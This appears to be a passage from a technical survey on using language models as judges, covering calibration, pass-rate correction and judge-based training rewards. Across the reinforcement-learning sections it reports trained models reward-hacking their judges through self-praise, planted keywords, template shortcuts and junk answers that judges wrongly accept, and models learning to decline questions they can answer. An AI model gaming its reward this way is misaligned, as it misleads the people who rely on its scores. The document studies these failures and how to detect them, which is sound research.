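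Severity can vary with the quality of the essay. In Portuguese, the judges averaged 62 points above the human mark on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Some essays are in the weakest fifth only because the human marker was unusually harsh, so any other marker would tend to score them higher. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other person's marks. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets. The third set showed no clear pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

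Adjusting for severity did not reliably change the judges' ranking, although Sunkavalli had expected it to. The test estimated each judge's offset on a random half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and then ranked the judges by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap involved a difference of only .029, and chance alone could produce differences of up to .107.

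This null result rules out only large reversals. The judges' weighted kappas ranged from .18 to .38 on the full set of essays, and the test could detect a reversal only if it covered about half of that range.

### Subtracting the offset

If a judge marks 150 points too low on average, the natural remedy is to add 150 points to every score. Sunkavalli tried this in an exploratory trial outside the pre-registered plan. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset from a small set of human-marked anchor essays, measured the error on 400 other essays, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The error measure was the root-mean-square error, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large misses.

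Averaged over the judges, the error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the gain came from the first ten. Stretching or shrinking the scale as well as shifting it brought the error to 154, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible method, matching the whole distribution of the judge's scores to the human one, did worse (178) because it fitted quirks of the anchor essays.

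The error stops falling because the offset is only one part of it:

error² = offset² + remaining error²

Applying this to five of the judges shows how much a perfect offset correction could achieve:

| Judge | Offset | Correlation with human marks | Error | Error without the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | 204 | 160 |
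| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 | 153 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error of the five before correction and the smallest after it, so a team that plans to calibrate its judge should compare candidates after calibration. Even the corrected errors are large. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so a grader that gave every essay the average mark would have an error of about 180. Calibrated judges beat that by a fairly small margin, although some of their remaining error comes from noise in the human marks.

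With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed essays that had passing human marks, and these false fails made up 56 percent of all essays. Calibration with 100 anchors cut them to 10 percent, but false passes rose from 1 to 16 percent because the correction also raised the scores of essays with failing human marks. In total, the share of essays with the wrong pass-or-fail result fell from 57 to 26 percent.

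Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make such decisions unassisted. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) go further and advise against using language models' labels for any high-stakes decision about an individual, such as hiring or a clinical diagnosis, except as advice under strict human oversight.

An offset measured on a few anchors may be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues propose a regression that estimates the difference between judge and human, along with a range of plausible values. The team can decide beforehand the largest difference it would consider negligible, and treat the two as equivalent only if the entire range falls within that limit. An offset also applies to only one version of a judge, since every upgrade Sunkavalli tested changed the severity.

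### Correcting a pass rate

For pass/fail verdicts, a team can often correct the overall pass rate even though it can't tell which individual verdicts are wrong. The outputs that a judge passes are a mixture of good ones it rightly accepts and bad ones it wrongly accepts. If *t* is the true pass rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives:

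observed rate = (1 − specificity) + *t* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for *t* gives the corrected pass rate:

*t* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. If 769 of 1,000 outputs are good, the judge passes about 731 of them and 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800, matching the observed 80 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

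The correction makes the uncertainty larger, and a team has to report that too. With 10,000 judged outputs, the uncorrected rate of 80 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of only 0.8 points, which is precise but excludes the true value of 77. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*g* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*b*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

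Here *p* is the observed rate, *N* is the number of judged outputs, *Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* is the specificity. The numbers of outputs that people labelled good and bad are *g* and *b*. If people label 200 random outputs, about 154 will be good and 46 bad, and the margin is 6.3 points. Nearly all of that margin comes from the small number of labels, so judging a million more outputs would hardly reduce it.

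Dividing by (sensitivity + specificity − 1) amplifies errors when the judge is weak. For the Python judge, the divisor is 0.21, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by almost five. If the divisor is zero, the judge accepts good and bad outputs equally often, and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

A more subtle problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between the systems it scores. Camuffo and colleagues warn that even a model with 95 percent accuracy can badly distort a comparison if its errors are related to whatever the researcher is studying. Self-preference does exactly this. Imagine two systems that both have a true pass rate of 80 percent:

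- System A belongs to the judge's own family, and the judge accepts 40 percent of its bad outputs and all of its good ones. Its observed pass rate is 88 percent.
- System B is unrelated, and the judge rejects all of its bad outputs along with 2.5 percent of its good ones. Its observed pass rate is 78 percent.

The judge is right 95 percent of the time overall, yet it scores two equally good systems 10 points apart. Pooling the human labels for both systems gives a sensitivity of 0.9875 and a specificity of 0.80. With those values, the correction formula changes the observed rates to 86 and 74 percent, which widens the false gap to about 13 points. The team has to estimate the error rates separately for each system, which takes more labels.

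### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way of combining many judge scores with a few human labels. It starts with the judge's average over all the outputs. People then label a random sample of them, and the team adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's scores on that sample:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human label − judge's score) on the labelled sample

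If the judge passes 80 percent of 10,000 outputs, its uncorrected pass rate is 0.80. On a labelled sample of 200, the judge passes 160 and people pass 154, so the average difference between the human and judge scores is −0.03 and the corrected estimate is 0.77. The method also works for scores out of ten and for any pattern of judge errors, provided that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs in question or the team reweights them, as in the earlier example with borderline cases.

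The uncertainty depends mainly on how much the difference between the human label and the judge's score varies across outputs. If the judge is good, most differences are zero and a few human labels are enough. If the judge is poor, the differences can vary more than the human labels themselves, and the team would be better off using the human labels alone.

A refinement avoids this by giving the judge a weight, *w*:

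estimate = average human label + *w* × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting *w* = 1 gives the basic method, and setting *w* = 0 uses only the human labels. The team can estimate the best weight from the labelled sample, based on how well the judge's scores track the human ones there.

The table gives approximate 95 percent margins of error, in percentage points, for 200 random human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts:

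| Method | Judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70; 77 percent of outputs good | Python judge with sensitivity 0.96 and specificity 0.25; 92.5 percent of outputs good |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.8 | ±3.7 |
| Corrected pass rate | ±6.3 | ±15 |
| Prediction-powered inference, *w* = 1 | ±4.6 | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best *w* | ±4.3 | ±3.5 |

The corrected pass rate is no more precise than the estimate from the 200 human labels alone in either case. However, a team can calculate it with sensitivity and specificity from an earlier set of labels, as long as those rates still hold, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels from the outputs whose pass rate it estimates. The weighted version does best in both columns, but the lenient Python judge adds almost nothing to the labels. The better judge is worth having, since a team without it would need about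 370 labels to reach the same margin of 4.3 points.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so a few labelling mistakes can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are good and 100 are bad, the judge is perfect, and the human labeller mislabels 5 percent of each group. The labeller marks 45 good outputs as bad and 5 bad ones as good, so 140 outputs are labelled bad. The judge correctly accepts the 45 good ones among them, so its measured specificity is only 95/140, or 68 percent.

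Correcting the pass rate with that figure gives the labeller's pass rate of 86 percent instead of the true 90 percent. Prediction-powered inference has the same problem.

Having several people label each output reduces such mistakes. If each person independently mislabels 5 percent of outputs, having two people label every output and a third settle their disagreements lowers the error rate to about 0.7 percent. Extra labelers help with slips of attention, but less so if the rubric misleads everyone in the same way.

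### When experts disagree

On some tasks, competent people disagree even when they are careful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

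Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, about what chance would give. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards across all judgments. Among judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68 percent.

Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments in which one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, each labeled with one researcher's preference.

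They estimated human accuracy on these pairs at 77 percent by checking how often other researchers' scores favored the same proposal as the label. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who provided the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

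The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, plus or minus roughly ten points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agentic benchmarks at the time. The scores were low partly because models focused too much on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the rubric told them not to do. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points.

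A perfect judge would not score 100 percent on such a test either. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and each expert independently picks it with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

An agreement rate of 77 percent gives *a* = 0.87, so a perfect judge would match about 87 percent of the labels. At the original 53 percent, *a* would be 0.62, and a perfect judge would match only about 62 percent. The filtering made the test usable, but the results come from cases where one expert saw a clear difference, so they are weak evidence of how models handle contested cases.

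The calculation assumes that a right answer exists, but transcripts of the discussions suggest that this was only sometimes true. In 17 percent of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time or information could resolve those disagreements. But 23 percent came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21 percent from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using a language model to label anything where expert disagreement is meaningful, as in the last two cases. A team that does so anyway should at least keep each expert's label, because a single agreed label would hide the disagreement.

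A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

When a task has a measurable outcome, researchers can use it to judge a model's choices without needing experts to agree on which were good. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had AI models design a series of experiments on eight research problems while a separate coding agent carried them out. The score depended on how much computing a model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the TASTE result, because designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between written proposals.

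## When the judge supplies the training reward

A correction based on human labels works as long as the judge keeps scoring the same kind of output. In reinforcement learning, the outputs shift towards whatever earns higher scores. A bias that affects one answer in a hundred at the start of training can affect most answers by the end, and the earlier correction will no longer be accurate.

### How a score changes the model

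Most of the experiments in this section use a common training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One training step has four parts:

1. The model under training writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight or sixteen.
2. The judge scores each answer against the rubric, and the score becomes that answer's reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage.
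4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage has a larger effect.

The formula for the advantage is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains four answers that deserve 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The table shows what three different judges would do with them:

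| Judge | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.071 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Too harsh by 0.2 on every answer | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.071 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Adds 0.2 for self-praise, which only the last answer contains | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.050 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

The harsh judge lowers the mean by as much as it lowers each reward, so the subtraction removes the offset and the model learns what it would have learned from the accurate judge. The bonus for self-praise doesn't cancel, because only the worst answer gets it. That answer now ties with the best, and the algorithm makes both more likely and the two middling answers less likely.

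If all four answers contained self-praise, the bonus would cancel like any other offset. The habit would persist, though, because an answer without self-praise would score 0.2 less than the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale, so a judge that uses only half the score range has the same effect as one that uses the full range. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant without the division. In that variant, offsets still cancel, but a judge that spreads its scores widely changes the model more.

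An offset in the judge's scores cancels only if it applies to every response in the group. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models that earned a fixed 0.5 for saying "I don't know". In a setup like this, a harsh judge lowers the reward for answering but not for declining, so the model learns to decline too often.

Random noise in the scores does less lasting harm than a bonus for self-praise, because its errors vary in direction from group to group while the bonus pushes the same way every time. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how noise can flip the sign of an answer's advantage. In the example, if each score has independent noise with a typical size of 0.1, the best answer gets a negative advantage about one time in eight.

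### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell whether a rising score means better answers, or which of the judge's biases is responsible if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by planting one known bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One judge model gives the clean score, from 0 to 1. Another checks only for the planted feature and returns a bonus of 1 or 0. The researchers can follow the two parts separately, while the training algorithm uses only the total. Two of the researchers re-scored answers from 24 evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the judge model's clean scores by 0.095 on average.

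They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The four planted features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed layout, which made eight settings across the two datasets. They dated the onset of reward hacking to the step at which the total reward had diverged from the clean score and the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Because that step depends on the thresholds, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

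The model hacked the reward in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were a warm tone on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model seldom produced those features on those tasks. The last column gives the score on a benchmark that matches the training task: IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench for the medical questions.

| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
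|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 31.7 (IFBench) |
| VerInstruct | None (clean training) | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| None | – | – | – | 42.8 (HealthBench) |
| HealthBench | None (clean training) | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
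| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

All six hacked models scored below the cleanly trained model. On VerInstruct, the hacked models also scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, only the self-praising model did, but the other two lost most of the gain from training.

The damage did not always lower scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a judge model. The model that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after clean training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores to some of the same habits.

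### Which biases a model finds

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how soon a model finds a bias and "exploitability" for how quickly it then uses the bias. They link discoverability to the odds ratio in the table, which is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer does. They measured this ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. When the ratio is high, the feature tends to appear in good answers, so training on quality makes it more common even without the bonus. Self-praise appeared mostly in unsuccessful answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it.

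Within each dataset, a lower ratio always went with a later onset. The pattern is looser across both datasets, since the highest ratio (1.09) went with only the third-earliest onset. Six runs of one small model are too few to confirm the relationship. The size of the bonus also has some effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70.

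The model seems to exploit a judge's bias more readily when the rewarded feature is easy to produce. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the rewarded words rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share with the fixed layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it managed the layout 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent.

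Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a prediction that a team can make before training. They studied junk answers that judge models sometimes mark as correct on mathematics problems. For each kind of junk, they calculated its exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers of that kind × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. If 2 percent are one kind of junk and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, about 3.1 of them earn a reward at each step. If another 0.5 percent are a second kind of junk and the judge accepts 90 percent of those, about 1.2 earn a reward. The model will probably exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

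The model exploited at least one kind of junk in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. But exposure at the start doesn't predict what happens later. In some runs, a kind that the judge accepted more often eventually took over. The set-up was also artificial, because Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of junk to the model's earlier training data. Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers had been junk of the kinds under study.

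Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems that started from a model with added junk, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. This is because an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer answers. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. If it accepts six out of eight, each gets only 0.58. On a hard problem, a piece of junk may be the only answer the judge accepts, so it gets the larger advantage.

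### Finding the onset in training logs

In real training, a team has no separate clean score to check. Wang and colleagues therefore built an AI agent that tries to find when reward hacking starts, using the prompts, rubrics, answers, step numbers and overall reward that a team would have. The agent can read answers from any step, run Python code and keep track of its hypotheses.

Its best version came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six hacked runs. It was 82 steps late on the fixed layout, where the change was so gradual that the reference onset could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Its errors totaled 120 steps over all six runs, compared with 198 for the best general-purpose coding agent. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking entirely in three runs. The agent's model calls cost about five cents per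 run.

In its successful searches, the agent compared early and late answers to find a suspicious habit, counted how often the habit appeared at steps in between, and then examined the steps where the count rose. People can do the same by hand. An exploratory version that compared mainly the first and last steps recognised the hacking but placed its start at the very end of training.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, and most of the biases left obvious traces in the wording or layout.

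### OpenAI's goblins

A similar problem occurred in a commercial product, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how the company's models began to overuse goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit was harmless compared with the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, but it became more common in later models.

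In the data for GPT-5.4, investigators found that "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. However, its instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained some of the difference without any fault in training.

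OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards that answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received during reinforcement learning with the rewards for other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

Requests for fantasy stories may produce both more goblins and higher playfulness scores, so a team that compared answers across all tasks could attribute an effect of the task to the word. Comparing answers to the same task rules this out, but an answer with a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. To check whether the word itself raises the score, a team could replace the goblin with an ordinary metaphor and score the answer again. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a judge model of the kind discussed here or another type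 of scoring model, but the comparison works for either.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI also found many of these words in the data for supervised fine-tuning, which consists of example answers that the model learns to imitate. It describes a loop in which the reward makes the habit more common, some of the model's answers become examples for further training, and the model learns the habit again from them.

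OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used creature words at a higher rate than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the words. A team that removes a biased reward therefore also has to find the training data it influenced, which is possible only if the team has recorded which model wrote each example.

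### Related generators and judges

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own answers or those of a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

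For each student, the leakage is:

(win rate with the related judge − average win rate with both judges) / average win rate with both judges

The leakage score is averaged over the two students in a pair. If each student wins 60 percent of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40 percent with the other teacher, its average win rate is 50 percent and the leakage score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 percent.

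For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent with one small model and 27.9 percent with the other. It was also high for Llama and Gemini (16.4 and 21.9 percent), but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A judge from a different provider therefore doesn't always give a different verdict, perhaps because some models, such as GPT-4o and Llama, favor similar answers.

The effect persisted when a student of the judge wrote the training data for a new student, with a score of 19 to 22 percent. The score fell to 8.9 percent when the judge came from the same family and series as the teacher, and to 2.8 percent when it came from an older series in that family.

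The judges did not seem to recognise their students, since they did no better than about chance when asked to identify them. But a small text classifier told the three groups of students apart 82 percent of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between the GPT and Gemini students, from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

These experiments used models from 2024 and measured leakage in evaluation, without using the related judge as a reward in reinforcement learning. In the closest test, the teacher chose the better of two answers instead of writing them, and the score fell to 5.2 percent. The exposure calculation still suggests a reason for concern, because a student that already writes in its teacher's style will produce many answers that receive the teacher's bonus from the first step of training.

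A judge's scores alone may also transmit its traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models picked up a judge's hidden traits when their only contact with the judge was through the scores it gave. In one setting, the model moved towards the judge's trait in all eight pairs of runs.

Of the remedies Li and colleagues tried, adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples worked best. On pairs with human labels, this cut a measure of the judge's favouritism from 17.8 to 7.3. The adjustment fits the model's current answers, so a team would need to repeat it as training changes them.

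### Panels as the reward

A panel of judges should dilute any one judge's bias. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (not Soumik's paper with the same main title). They trained a small Qwen model on medical questions using five different judges and the same rubrics. The model's HealthBench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

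Averaging two judges' rewards worked less well than using the better judge alone. The trained model scored 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of the two. Liu and colleagues then dropped the answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5 percent of the total, and the score rose to 0.347. To drop an answer, they replaced its reward with the mean reward of the remaining answers in its group, which made its advantage zero.

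In the earlier example, suppose one judge gives the last answer 0.7 because of the self-praise and another gives it the 0.5 it deserves. Averaging the scores yields 0.6, the same as the two middling answers. Dropping the answer instead sets its advantage to zero, so the algorithm no longer rewards the self-praise, but it doesn't discourage the bad answer either. If both judges were biased toward self-praise, they would agree on 0.7, and neither method would remove the bonus.

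The best result, 0.364, came from combining DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, with more weight on whichever judge's score was more certain. This gain is uncertain because it depended heavily on the weighting and the threshold. Dropping answers without the weighting gave the same pair only 0.295, worse than either judge alone. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using 1,000 questions from the benchmark on which they reported the result. On a set of science questions, the panel's lead over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) could be due to chance.

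They also warn that dropping disagreements could remove an answer where one judge correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed. For a known bias, a direct fix may be simpler. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised the average answer length from 1,610 characters to 3,869, and a length penalty reduced it to 1,815 without lowering the score.

Yue and Vance show that a panel can fail badly when its judges have low confidence in the same correct answers. In 814 training runs, two small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Judges of a similar size, set to accept only the answers in which they had the most confidence, tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers of this kind among the 750 training questions. After training, a Llama model declined to name 98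 percent of the former states' capitals it could name before, though it still answered for present-day countries.

When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model got 94 percent of the answers right, so it had not forgotten them. They also copied another judge's decisions and set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. When they rejected none of the 12, Llama declined to answer 31 percent of the questions about former capitals. When they rejected all 12, it declined 97 percent.

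A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and the two models lost 85 and 95 percent of the category. The loss did not show up in the usual figures, accuracy and the overall share of "I don't know" replies, which looked much as they would with an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. To detect it, a team would have to compare the model's results before and after training separately for each kind of question.

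Yue and Vance got better results without any judge. They rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and for declining to answer when those samples disagreed. This method did about as well on new questions as training with the answer key, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former capitals. The method works only where answers are short enough to compare, and it can't correct errors the model makes consistently.

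### Testing rubrics with impossible tasks

Even a careful judge will reward bad answers if the rubric gives credit for them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests for this before training starts, using 169 tasks that no one can complete honestly with the evidence provided. One asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of prevention, so an honest answer has to explain why there is no such number.

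In the test, a language model writes a rubric from the task and its evidence. A second model reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well. A judge scores this answer and a prepared honest one. A checking model compares the second model's answer with a list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't allow. The rubric fails if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. In the ivermectin case, a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. The dishonest answer scored 100 and the honest one 36.

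Across 150 of the tasks, rubrics from eleven models failed between 8 and 26 percent of the time. On 45 especially hard tasks, the failure rate ranged from 36 to 98 percent, while rubrics built from the lists of permitted claims never failed. Even when told to reward faithful use of evidence, three of the stronger models failed on 22, 36 and 49 percent of the hard tasks.

The rates depend heavily on the checking model. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, one set of 45 failed 33 percent of the time according to Claude Opus 5 and 76 percent according to GPT-5.6 Sol. A team can use the test to compare rubrics with a fixed checker, but shouldn't treat the result as an absolute failure rate. A rubric that rewards refusing everything would also pass, so Qin and colleagues include 48 similar tasks that do have an answer.

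The test shows that a loophole exists, but it doesn't establish that a model will find it during training. The attacking model sees the rubric and targets its weaknesses, whereas a model in training usually sees only the prompt and must first find the loophole by chance. The tasks also cover only one kind of failure, unsupported conclusions, so the test would not detect a judge's preference for length or self-praise.

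### A judge kept out of training

A team can detect some reward hacking by having a separate judge score the model during training without using those scores as rewards. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to score every training answer but affordable for periodic checks.

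Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. If one judge were simply harsher than the other, the gap would stay the same, so its growth is better evidence of reward hacking than its size. The gap could also grow if a judge's errors depended on style and the model's style changed, so the researchers also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

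The remedy that gives the paper its title removes a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, so that no single trick earns reward every time. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On science questions, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points under ordinary training.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked the training judge against three outside judges from different developers, which they kept out of training. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected, which indicates false credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B,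 a more accurate judge, it was much lower but stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

An outside judge that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare the original model with the one trained using the more accurate judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9 percent to errors and other things it should avoid. A team should therefore have at least one outside judge assess overall quality without seeing the rubric.

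Outside judges can also share the training judge's errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which models trained on school mathematics passed their judge more often while their accuracy stayed flat. Judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers, so watching for a growing gap between judges would not have revealed the problem. An outside judge also loses some of its independence if the team repeatedly uses it to choose which version of the model to keep, because that selects for its biases too. People still need to label some answers from late in training, since labels collected at the start won't cover habits the model learned later.

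## When the judge decides what is released or changed

A judge's scores can change a product even when no one trains a model on them. They determine which versions pass a release gate, and a team choosing between models often runs the same test cases through each and picks the one with the highest average score. An automatic prompt optimiser makes this kind of choice repeatedly. A language model rewrites the product's instructions, the judge scores the resulting outputs, and the optimiser keeps the rewrite if the score rises.

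### Why the winning score is too high

A version can score highest because it is better or because the errors in its score happen to favour it. Suppose a team tests ten prompts on 100 cases each, and all ten have a true pass rate of 70 percent. Each measured rate will have a typical error of 4.6 points due to chance. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 77 percent on average and fall back to about 70 percent on fresh cases, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

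Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in prompt optimisation. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. The loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small selection set, and the researchers also scored it on 600 cases that the loop never used. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the unused cases when the set had 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256.

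A published optimiser called GEPA had the same problem. With 16 validation cases, its own scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on the banking queries, but the real gain was 1.2. On the mathematics problems, they implied a gain of 6.2 points, although the program had become 0.9 points worse.

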